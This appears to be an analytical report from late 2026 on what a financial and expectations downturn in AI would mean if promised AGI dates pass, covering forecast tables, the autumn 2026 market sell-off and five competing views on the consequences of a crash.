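# What an AI investment and expectations downturn would mean if AGI does not arrive when promised

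## What was promised and what a downturn would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Companies and investors have invested heavily in the field since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some estimates put the spending above $1 trillion for 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The money pays for specialised chips, the data centres that house and power them, and the frontier labs, which are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

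Part of what the labs offer their investors is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not exist yet. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The heads of all three labs have said publicly roughly when it might come, and the first of those dates are now arriving. If they pass without AGI, investors might withdraw, and research might then slow for lack of money. But investors sometimes lose faith in a technology that is advancing on schedule, and sometimes keep funding one that is years late, so this report distinguishes a missed timeline from a financing downturn. A missed timeline is a publicly stated date for AGI, or for a named step towards it, that passes without the promised result. A financing downturn is a large and lasting fall in AI share prices, lending or private funding, whatever its cause.

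### How the definition decides whether a promise failed

Researchers disagree about what AGI is. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects widely differing definitions: AI that can perform any intellectual function a human can, AI that learns on its own, AI that outperforms people economically and, in some versions, AI that is conscious. It cites Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued in 2023 that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were already AGI, as well as other researchers who think such models can never become AGI.

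Whether a promise of AGI was kept depends on the definition. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, anyone who promised AGI in 2024 was promising something that already existed. OpenAI and its backer Microsoft reportedly settled on a financial test of at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI is a long way from that. It ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, before costs, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a third standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

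The charter's standard is the hardest to score, because it requires comparing machines with people at paid jobs. Mazeika and colleagues tried this in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave real paid freelance projects to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI advanced further in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis,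 a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. So AI in late 2026 settles questions that had defeated the best mathematicians, but still falls short of hired professionals on most freelance projects. By the definition used here, that is not yet AGI, though a mathematician could reasonably disagree.

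### The dated promises

The table lists the best-known dates. Belsunces Gonçalves collected the original forecasts by Shane Legg, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk gave his in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| Who and when | What they said | Due | Later statement | Passed by 5 December 2026? |
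|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 2028 | 2023: same estimate | No |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year, within two years" | End of 2025 to April 2026 | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Yes |
| Altman, head of OpenAI, September 2024 | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, possible in "a few thousand days" | 2,000 days end in early 2030, 3,000 in late 2032 | January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No |
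| Amodei, head of Anthropic, October 2024 | "Powerful AI", his preferred term, could come "as early as 2026", or much later | 2026 at the earliest | January 2026: perhaps only one or two years away | Not quite |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, a full automated researcher by March 2028 | Yes for 2025 and September 2026; no for 2028 |
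| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | An AI that programs better than any human by March 2027 | March 2027 | November 2025: Kokotajlo puts AGI at around 2030 | No |
| Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, June 2025 | It "will begin to happen in 2030" | 2030 | January 2026: a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | No |

Musk's forecast missed most clearly. In April 2026 no system was smarter than the smartest human in every area, and he had already moved the date. Altman's two near-term forecasts are harder to judge. He wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, and programmers did work with agents in 2025. His other forecast depends on what a research intern has to be able to do, which is open to dispute. Amodei gave an earliest possible year but no latest one, so the end of 2026 cannot refute him. His company, Anthropic, was less careful. In March 2025 it told the US government that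 it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which is specific enough to check.

In the quotation, Hassabis seems to be dating the benefits of AGI, with AGI itself arriving somewhat earlier, because his words follow a passage in the interview about curing diseases and colonising the galaxy. Belsunces Gonçalves reads them as a date for AGI. Small misreadings like this matter when people later judge whose predictions were wrong.

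Most of the promised dates for AGI fall between 2026 and 2030, and most of the people who gave them hedged. A clear failure, in which a fixed date passes and an agreed test has not been met, will probably be rare. More often, the date will pass, the speaker will point to the hedge or to a looser definition of AGI, and investors will have to judge whether the promise has been broken.

### How a promise brings in money, staff and political support

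Sociologists of technology treat a promise of this kind as an act that has effects whether or not it comes true. Belsunces Gonçalves, who builds on earlier work by van Lente, Beckert and others, describes how these effects accumulate. When the technology does not yet exist and nobody can show that it will be profitable, a promise gives it a name, a use and a picture of the world with the technology in it. He calls this a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined product that engineers and companies present with the authority of science. Investors can act on this picture, which is much easier to produce than facts, as if it were true.

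Setting a date for AGI makes the opportunity to invest seem limited, and fear of missing out pushes investors to commit before the evidence is in. Two of his examples show how much money is involved. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to help it reach AGI. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, again with AGI research as the stated purpose.

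Researchers, founders and investors who share a belief about the future also form a community and work towards that future, while rivals who doubt it still have to compete for the same engineers. Politicians get involved because they fear another country will build AGI first. Belsunces Gonçalves points to military analysts' talk of an AGI "arms race" between the United States and China, and to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed. The money then funds progress that the public can see. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that larger models perform better, and ChatGPT's success appeared to confirm this, which made the promise of AGI more believable.

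He calls a long-lived form of this process "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at some vague future time, so almost nothing in the present can disprove it. Companies describe AGI as near when they need funds and as distant when someone asks for results. Citing van Lente and colleagues, he adds that broad technologies recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones because their promoters can always promise something else. Insulin is his example of a narrow technology, since it either works for diabetes or does not.

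This predicts that a missed date need not do much damage by itself, and Musk's forecast fits that prediction. But the paper is theoretical and rests on selected statements up to mid-2025. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the dates of the revisions with the dates of the funding rounds, which is what would show it. He also overstates how hard the promises are to check, since several rows of the table include a month. And he treats AGI as a technology without demonstrated feasibility, which was easier to defend in 2025 than after the results of 2026. His account of how promises work does not depend on that claim, because a sincere and accurate forecast would attract money in the same way.

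### Four combinations

Dates can be missed or not, and money can keep coming or not. All four pairings have happened.

| | Money keeps coming | Money falls away |
|---|---|---|
| **A date is missed** | Musk's 2024 forecast ran out by April 2026. In June his company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI firm xAI, raised $85.7 billion in the largest share listing up to then. | Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government plan of 1982 for reasoning computers, ended in 1992 short of its goals, during a wider fall in AI funding. |
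| **No date is missed** | OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. | AI share prices fell sharply in October and November 2026 while the models improved. |

The events do not fit neatly into the table's cells. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its investors were not betting on AGI alone. OpenAI's September goal of an automated research intern did fall due just before the 2026 sell-off, but Reuters and Axios do not mention it in their accounts of the causes.

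Events in one cell can also cause events in another. A missed date leads to a financing downturn only if enough investors were counting on it and then lose confidence. An expectations downturn is this widespread loss of belief that AI will do what was promised by the date given. A financing downturn can also cause a missed date, because a lab that cannot pay for chips may miss a date it would otherwise have met. An observer who sees only the missed date will blame the technology.

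### Autumn 2026: prices fell while capabilities rose

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Its shares reached a record close on 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI posted its mathematics manuscripts. By 13 November the company had lost about $1.8 trillion in market value, according to Euronews' *Nvidia has lost nearly $2tn in value* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise money privately. It had aimed for about $30 billion and gave investors until Friday 30 October to commit. Some cut their allocations, and the company lowered the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), a HedgeCo.Net news item. AI shares fell sharply that Friday, in a week when investors were asking whether spending on data centres would earn an adequate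 return.

The worst day was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the sell-off to the cost of AI infrastructure and the prospect of regulation after the elections. Basu and Berkowitz (2026), in *The AI industry's week from hell*, noted that a sharp rebound followed, but Nvidia kept falling.

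The sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive could shake the whole industry, according to *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026). Nvidia supplies its customers with investments and financial guarantees as well as chips, so companies worth trillions of dollars depend on it.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public during these weeks. On 10 November it announced plans to raise up to $64.4 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, roughly $600 billion less than investors had imagined some months before. In *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang's dramatic exit*, Garfinkle (2026) reported that investors said the company's business was intact and the strain lay in the wider AI story. The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November, but by the 24th they had fallen below the offering price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83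 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). They touched $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

The fall in the share price hurt people who had bought on the first morning, but Anthropic kept the $93.5 billion it had raised, the largest sum in any listing on record. That was more cash than it had first planned for, while another frontier lab struggled in the same month to find $20 billion. A fall in share prices and a shortage of funds for the labs are related, but an observer has to check for each separately.

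The recovery began on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after President Trump pressed for it. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher at $165.57, still below their October high of $239.24 (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Four days later Anthropic's shares rose 10.98%, their best day since listing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*).

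The rally was fragile. On 2 December Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that OpenAI was still having difficulty closing its funding round. On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.81% and the Nasdaq 2.37%, by Xinhua's closing figures, after news that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. One trader told the Austrian news agency APA that the recovery looked increasingly tactical and that conviction in a turnaround was missing (*US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende*, 2026). The fall since October is large, but after two months it is too early to call it lasting.

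### Which causes had to do with AGI

Several of the causes had nothing to do with AGI. The Huang affair is the clearest example. Nvidia opened at $165.57 after a 33% jump, which implies that it had closed at about $124 the previous Friday, 48% below its October high. The news that one executive was coming back restored about a third of that loss within minutes, though nothing about AI had changed over the weekend. The figure is rough, since part of the jump may have been relief that the confusion was over, and opening prices are noisy. But an analyst who took Nvidia's fall as a measure of disbelief in AI would have been badly wrong.

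Interest rates are a second such cause. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5% in early December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate within days. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance. They also reduce the present value of future profits. At 5% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 61 cents today, compared with 68 cents at 4%. This most affects companies whose profits are far in the future, which include AI companies even if every forecast about the technology is right. The election results and the local votes against data centres are also causes of this kind, since they affect where companies can build and under what rules.

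The remaining doubt, about returns, does concern AI. Investors worried about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment in chips and data centres, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Even after their first fall, Anthropic's shares cost about 40 times the company's past year of sales, which makes sense only if rapid growth continues for years. This doubt resembles a missed AGI timeline because both concern timing, but here revenue was late. The fund managers Reuters interviewed separated this doubt from a loss of belief in AI. "Investors still believe in AI but are becoming more selective," said David Miller of Catalyst Funds. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth thought investors saw nothing inherently wrong with Anthropic and were "just skeptical of this market". Two fund managers are a small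 sample, and professional investors have reasons to sound calm about shares they may own. But their account fits the order of events better than a collapse of belief in AGI would, because the sell-off accelerated in the same weeks as some of the field's strongest technical results.

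## Five views of what a crash would do

The fund managers whom Reuters interviewed in November 2026 thought investors had become more selective about AI but still believed in it. They may be wrong, or prices may fall much further for some other reason. People who have written about a full crash agree on little except that many investors would lose money. Some expect cheap data centres and a productive decade, others expect a recession, and some expect AI research to continue almost undisturbed. People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether a crash would be good or bad.

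Most of these arguments date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the writers were reacting to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed users when it came out in August 2025. Several of their claims about what AI cannot do have since proved wrong, but their arguments about money and politics mostly still hold. In this section, "crash" means a financing downturn. Only some of the writers think an expectations downturn would come with it.

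### Investors lose their money and the technology stays

The economist Carlota Perez supplied the theory behind this view in her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected inventions that changes the whole economy, usually with the help of a cheap new input and a new infrastructure. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) counts five since the 1770s: the original industrial revolution, the age of steam and railways, the age of steel and electricity, the age of oil and mass production, and the present age of computing and communications.

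Perez divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the installation period, governments step back and financiers pay for experiments whose outcome nobody can foresee. Early profits draw in speculators, who pay for far more railway or cable than anyone yet needs. Then the bubble bursts, and the recession that follows is the turning point between the two periods. In the deployment period, businesses everywhere learn to use what the speculators built and "the fabric of the whole economy is rewoven", as Perez writes in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery. She told an interviewer in *The Crash* that deployment lasts two or three decades, and gave the Victorian boom and the postwar golden age as examples.

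A crash helps because it makes the infrastructure cheap. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to lay a cable network and goes bankrupt, and a buyer takes the network for $1 billion. The buyer has a tenth of the cost to recover, so it can charge far less and still make money, and businesses that could not have paid the original price can start up. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, this happened after the dot-com boom, when the telecoms companies that had laid optical fibre went bankrupt and the internet companies that came later used the fibre for almost nothing.

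William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, calls such episodes "productive bubbles". Speculators build infrastructure years before people learn by trial and error what it is good for. The builders fail, but "no one tore up the railroad tracks", as he wrote in a November 2025 essay. But he doubts that large language models can justify their cost in business, because they need so much electricity and human checking, and he thinks small models trained on carefully chosen data may do better. In Project Syndicate's *In Search of the AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (2025), he also says the damage depends on whether the bubble spreads from financial markets to the wider economy, which he considers unclear.

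DeLong (2025), in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, finds the essay good but "greatly oversimplified". An economic historian, he counts at least twelve forces in the AI boom, only six of them familiar from earlier bubbles. The new ones include near-monopolies that invest to defend themselves and enthusiasts with an almost religious purpose. He still expects the infrastructure and the capabilities to outlast the investors' losses. He guesses that users will gain a great deal from cheap AI while the companies that make the models gain little.

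Hobart and Huber, two partners at a technology investment firm, go further and recommend bubbles. In *Boom* (2024) they argue that modern societies have become too afraid of risk to make large technical advances, and that bubbles are one of the few things that overcome this fear. Investors who share a picture of the future pay for many experiments at once, and each investment makes the next one safer. In the 1990s, internet providers and search engines made online shops a safer investment. The shops supported businesses funded by advertising, and the advertising paid for free content, which made internet access more valuable. Hobart and Huber call this an inflection bubble, because investors are betting that the future will differ sharply from the past. They contrast it with a mean-reversion bubble, such as the one in American subprime mortgages, which does much more harm.

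That distinction is easier to draw afterwards than at the time. Bayesian Investor's review, *Boom* (2024), judged the case for bubbles "somewhat true", partly because the book redefines a bubble in ways that help make that case true. The New Atlantis review, *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, also found the definitions unclear. Hobart agreed in an interview that the book is an exhortation. An investor in 2026 cannot use it to tell which kind of bubble AI is, if it is one.

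The problem for AI is that so much of the money buys short-lived chips. Railway track lasts for decades, but most hyperscalers write off their chips over five years, and Stratechery suggests even that may be generous. Buildings and power supply last longer, 15 to 20 years according to Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood. Ideas last longest. In 1999 Microsoft, which was fighting Netscape for control of the web browser, added a feature that let a page fetch new data without reloading. The feature helped make it possible to do office work in a browser, long after the companies of the boom had gone.

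The hopeful view assumes that much of the spending goes on things that outlast a bankruptcy, that somebody will have a use for them, and that the losses stop with shareholders. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* makes the last condition explicit, saying that innovation-driven bubbles can bring real benefits when they are financed by equity rather than debt. Equity losses fall on shareholders, but a bank whose borrowers do not repay may fail to pay its own creditors, and then people who never bought an AI share lose money too.

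Perez argues that deployment brings a golden age only if governments rein in finance and steer investment, a condition that people who borrow her theory tend to leave out. In 2024 she wrote that "the technologies are there, the politics are not". She also does not think AI is a new revolution. She compares it with plastics, which transformed many industries in the 1930s but belonged to the age of mass production. On that reading, an AI crash would be one more shock late in the fifth revolution rather than the turning point of a sixth. The fifth revolution's own bubble burst in 2000, and in her view its golden age still depends on political action.

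### The losses spread and discredit the field

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, thinks they are at most one part of AGI. In his view they lack a way to mark a statement as true or false, which is why they assert falsehoods with confidence. After the launch of GPT-5 he told the writer Bryan McMahon that language models alone were not the "royal road to AGI", and that AI had been in an era of diminishing returns for some time. McMahon's essay, which *The American Prospect* published in September 2025, builds a case for economic disaster on that judgement:

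1. Making models bigger no longer improves them much, so AGI is not close.
2. Investors have paid prices that only AGI could justify.
3. The US economy and stock market lean on a handful of technology companies.
4. So when investors accept that AGI is not coming, the losses will reach far beyond Silicon Valley.

McMahon's evidence on prices includes 498 AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion each and $2.7 trillion together. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and to break even only once its revenue reached $100 billion a year. Seven technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500, and in the first half of 2025 spending on AI infrastructure added more to US growth than consumer spending did. He expects Nvidia to fall first and hardest, followed by companies such as Tesla whose share prices rest on promises about robots. He then expects losses to spread to everyone else who made the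 same bet, as they all try to sell at once. He compares this to 2007, when losses on American mortgages grew into a worldwide recession.

Storm reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, written in late 2025 for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research organisation critical of mainstream economics. He gives four reasons why the bubble must burst. Revenue will not cover costs, because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid and Chinese rivals sold similar models for a small fraction of the price. Companies are borrowing to buy equipment that loses its value within a few years. Data centres take about two years to build and will take longer as builders run short of workers and power connections. And language models, he argues, have stopped getting much better at hard tasks.

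By Storm's figures, the price of processing a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. Over a somewhat longer period, a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens to about 22,000. With a hundred times as many tokens at a fiftieth of the price, the cost of each query about doubled, from just under half a cent to just under one cent. Storm says the total cost of running AI applications grew about tenfold in two years. Unless his figures are badly mismatched, much of that growth must come from people sending more queries. Those extra queries are a problem if users do not pay for them, but they are also a sign of rising demand.

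Storm concedes that "some useful technology and infrastructure will survive", but he disagrees with the admirers of productive bubbles about which uses will survive. He expects companies to keep the tools that weaken workers' bargaining power, and armies and intelligence agencies to keep the tools for surveillance, but he does not expect the promised cures and savings to materialize. In his account, the lasting harm is that the public has learned to distrust what it reads because so much of it is machine-made.

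The technical half of this view has held up poorly. Storm wrote that language models could not reason reliably and never would, which is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. AI agents also became far better at paid freelance projects over about the same period. Marcus may still be right that today's models will never become AGI by themselves, but McMahon's argument also depended on progress stalling soon enough to frighten investors, and it did not stall.

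However, a crash could happen even if AI progress does not stall. Railways worked, but railway investors were still ruined. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), who has written a book about the panic of 1873, fears that speculative money will lead to overbuilding in AI and then a crash "as euphoria collides with a disappointing reality". *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), published in the Irish Times two days after the worst fall of the autumn sell-off, argues that the longer the investment surge and its financial engineering continue, the more damage the end is likely to do. This argument depends on overbuilding and debt, not on the limits of language models. History gives it some support. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust.

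The best reply to the bubble story comes from the journalist Derek Thompson, who had believed it but became less confident in 2026. In Perez's pattern, companies build first and the income comes too late, but AI companies' revenue was rising at a historic rate along with their spending. The flat OpenAI revenue that investors learned of on 4 December counts against his argument, though it covers only one company over two months.

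McMahon also asked how markets would cope if Nvidia lost more than half its value. In autumn 2026, Nvidia lost almost half. The Nasdaq's correction was much smaller than the 80% fall he cites for the dot-com crash, and the market soon recovered part of the loss. This is mildly reassuring, but it is not much of a test, because a six-week fall gives lenders little time to run into trouble.

### Share prices say little about AGI

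Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wrote *Bubble Politics* to warn colleagues who dismiss all talk of bubbles. He accepts that there may be an AI bubble but still thinks AI will change the world soon. He points out that investors can't buy "AI being a big deal", only things loosely connected with it, such as chips, data centres or shares in particular companies. The stock market overreacted to R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It hardly reacted to OpenAI's first models that reason at length before answering, which mattered more.

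Many AI investments can also succeed only if others fail. Some investors have paid for vast data centres in the Gulf, on the theory that a few countries will run AI for the whole world. Others have paid for national data centres, on the theory that every country will want its own. At least one theory must be wrong, and the investors who relied on it will lose heavily even if people use as much AI as anyone had hoped. Leicht sees the same conflict between frontier labs and the smaller companies that sell products built on the labs' models, because they cannot both keep most of the revenue.

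Losses of this kind need not cause a crash, because the money could move from losing AI investments to winning ones. Leicht gives two reasons why it might leave AI altogether. The first is that AI companies depend on governments for building permits, leniency over copyright and large purchases. If politicians begin to think AI is overhyped, they withdraw support, investors see more risk and sell, and the falling prices persuade more politicians. The second is that AI looks like a bubble. Many shareholders are not firm believers in AI, and they may sell because they expect others to.

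From this he concludes that a burst bubble would leave AI progress largely intact. The frontier labs would lose some of their value and some access to computing power. But he argues that many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries", and that companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. He wrote, "Arguably, all the compute to build 'AGI' is already in the pipeline."

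He worries about the effect on policy. Experts on advanced AI earned their reputation in government by being right that AI would move faster than expected. A crash would look like proof that they were wrong, and he expects them to lose credibility. Politicians who waived rules for the sake of AI would face environmentalists, copyright holders and unions saying they had been fooled. Proposals against catastrophic risks would lose what support they have, because they depend on a belief in rapid progress. Populists who want a crackdown on technology companies would have an excuse to ignore everyone who understands the subject.

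Prices fell in the autumn of 2026 while the models improved, which supports his main claim. His confidence in the labs is harder to share, because commitments to build may not be carried out. Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still cut orders for undelivered chips. OpenAI's trouble raising money that autumn also suggests that a change in investors' mood can affect a lab quickly. He has to assume that the leading labs have enough money and hardware to wait out a downturn, and that the next steps in AI will not need much more of either.

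If prices track AI progress badly, both the record prices of early October and the lower prices of November were poor evidence of how near AGI was. Leicht does not show, however, that prices contain no information.

### A crash is the best chance to restrict AI

Since 2024, some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have argued that a crash would probably be their best chance to get governments to restrict AI development. They see the AI companies' wealth and prestige as the main obstacle, and a crash would reduce both. Executives would be busy keeping their companies alive and have less time for lobbying, and journalists who had admired the companies would start asking where the money went. This would briefly give a coalition that is too weak today a chance to win.

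The campaigners have a broad coalition in mind. Artists and writers object to companies copying their work, environmentalists object to data centres, labour groups object to the treatment of data labellers, and others are fighting deepfakes. None of these groups needs to believe in AGI, so the campaigners favour measures they could all agree on: limits on the computing power used for AI, bans on collecting data without permission, protections for workers, and liability for harm caused by products. They concede that rules aimed at AGI itself would become harder to pass, because after a crash the public would doubt that AGI is possible.

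These campaigners think preparing for a crash is better than the usual alternative, which is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments but not to destroy much. Nobody knows when such an accident will happen, and if AI can cause one that convinces everybody, it is already dangerous. The industry could also survive the accident by promising safer versions. The campaigners think a crash has none of these drawbacks and is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

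Perez's history gives the idea some support. She said in *The Crash* that after a bubble collapses "conditions are ripe for political forces to regulate the financial markets". But the example she returns to is the 1930s, when some countries built welfare states and Germany turned to Hitler. Leicht and the campaigners both expect a crash to cause anger at technology companies. Leicht fears that anger because he thinks it would lead to bad law, while the campaigners would accept clumsy restrictions as long as they slowed AI down.

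The most serious objection is that the government might rescue the industry. Storm says that OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a government loan guarantee in late 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", though he later said he opposed bailouts for individual companies. In November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive while its shares were falling. This does not prove that he would pay for a rescue, but it suggests that his government does not see a weak AI industry as an opportunity. The sell-off also counts against the campaigners' view that prices would fall first and political change would follow, because the prospect of regulation after the midterm elections was one of its causes.

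Their view assumes that a crash would weaken the companies more than help from a frightened government would strengthen them, and that the opportunity would last long enough for laws to pass. It also assumes that rules about data, labour and liability would slow the development of dangerous AI, not just make it more expensive for small companies.

### A crash costs safety work its donors and its hearing

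Other people with the same fears expect a crash to hurt them by reducing their funding. AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and testing them for dangers. Much of its charitable funding comes from people who made their money in technology, some of whom own shares in AI companies. Their fortunes could halve within months. Selling the AI shares in advance would not protect them completely, because other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably be falling at the same time. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money does the most good and pays for much of this research, suffered a similar loss in 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed along with a fund that had promised the movement large sums.

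The same crash would damage the reputation of people who had warned loudly about powerful AI. They would look like alarmists, or as if they had fallen for the same hype as the investors. Legislators would see no need to hurry. Cancelled projects and hostile articles would lower morale and cause quarrels, which would lead to more hostile articles. Those who make this argument think the public would be reasoning poorly. They say that a halving of AI share prices might move their own estimate of when transformative AI will arrive by a couple of years, and would barely change how much they think society should spend on safety.

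In spring 2024, the prices of Nvidia share options implied a volatility of about 60% a year. On a logarithmic scale, a halving is a fall of 0.69, or a little more than one standard deviation at that volatility. If returns follow a normal distribution on that scale, a rough estimate of the chance that Nvidia ends a year at less than half its price is 12% to 18%, depending on the assumed average return. This estimate doesn't rely on any theory about AI, because a halving could happen in an ordinary bad year for such a volatile share. In 2026, Nvidia came close to halving in six weeks.

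If the crash happens because AI is progressing slowly, the danger is further off and the lost funding for safety work matters less. Some donors therefore keep their AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging, so that they will be richest when safety work is most urgent. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would have done about ten times as well as the market, and a donor who had sold them would have given up most of that gain.

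Critics reply that a donor who profits from AI companies has a reason not to restrain them. A less obvious objection is that someone who thinks safety work can succeed only if progress slows should want money in that case, and so should hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. The choice between these assets and AI shares depends on whether extra money does more good when progress is fast or slow.

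Mission hedging works badly in a crash like that of autumn 2026, when the donors' shares fall while the technology keeps advancing. This is the worst case for this view, and its holders foresaw it, writing that disappointing revenue alone could start a sell-off while capabilities kept improving. They are right about the overall harm only if safety groups have little money in reserve, donors give less when their wealth falls, and politicians take a fall in share prices as evidence that warnings about AI were wrong.

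People who welcome a crash and people who fear it both think belief in AGI would fall and established safety organisations would lose influence. The campaigners conclude that donors should fund a movement outside those organisations now, because groups that advise companies and ministries on the assumption of rapid progress would have little to say once nobody believed in it.

### What would count against a belief in near-term AGI

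In October 2025, sceptics within the effective altruism movement began asking its believers in near-term AGI to say in advance whether, and by how much, they would change their minds if the AI bubble burst. The sceptics worried that without such a commitment, believers could make any outcome fit their theory. A forecaster can reinterpret an old prediction until it comes out true, or postpone the predicted date by a year every year, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars.

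One reply distinguished finance as an input to AGI from finance as an indicator of it. Labs without money cannot train large models, so a crash could delay AGI even if everyone still believed in it. A crash could also indicate that AGI is far away, since investors may know something about how close it is, but it is evidence of this only if a crash is more likely when AGI is far away than when it is near.

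How much a crash should change a forecast of AGI depends on how much more likely the crash is if AGI is not coming. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. If a crash is three times as likely when AGI is not coming by then as when it is, the odds after the crash fall to 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. If the crash is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 40%. These figures are invented, but by the same reasoning a crash that follows a rise in interest rates should change few minds, while one that follows years of companies finding that AI cannot do their work should change many. To commit in advance to a revised forecast, a forecaster would have to specify the cause of the crash as well as its size.

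Some believers answered that even a 10% chance of AGI within a decade would justify their work, so a crash would make no practical difference. But money spent on AI is not available for preventing nuclear war or pandemics, so a fall from 40% to 10% should matter to somebody choosing between them. One believer said that the markets were mostly on the believers' side. Another participant objected that high share prices do not require AGI, since models that only made office workers much more productive could justify them. The sceptics agreed, and added that the analysts' reports they had read treated AI as an extension of ordinary software and did not seriously consider AGI. If so, a boom is not evidence that AGI is near. They thought a bust would still be evidence that AGI is further away, since AI would have failed to meet even these modest expectations. That inference is sound only if the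 bust results from the limits of what AI can do, rather than from the price of electricity or a debt that came due too early.

Leicht advises against public commitments of this sort. He thinks that for most people it is "probably not even worth it" to put doubts on record now, because opponents would quote them as a sign of panic. He also recommends that experts who had promised rapid progress keep quiet for a while after a crash. That may be good advice for somebody who needs politicians' trust next year, but it would deprive everyone else of evidence about whose judgement to trust.

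### The factual questions

The writers disagree partly about values, such as how much economic damage a slower AI industry would be worth. But much of the disagreement is about facts:

- Can AI earn enough without AGI? Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years, it must grow 64% a year, or about 2.7 times in all.
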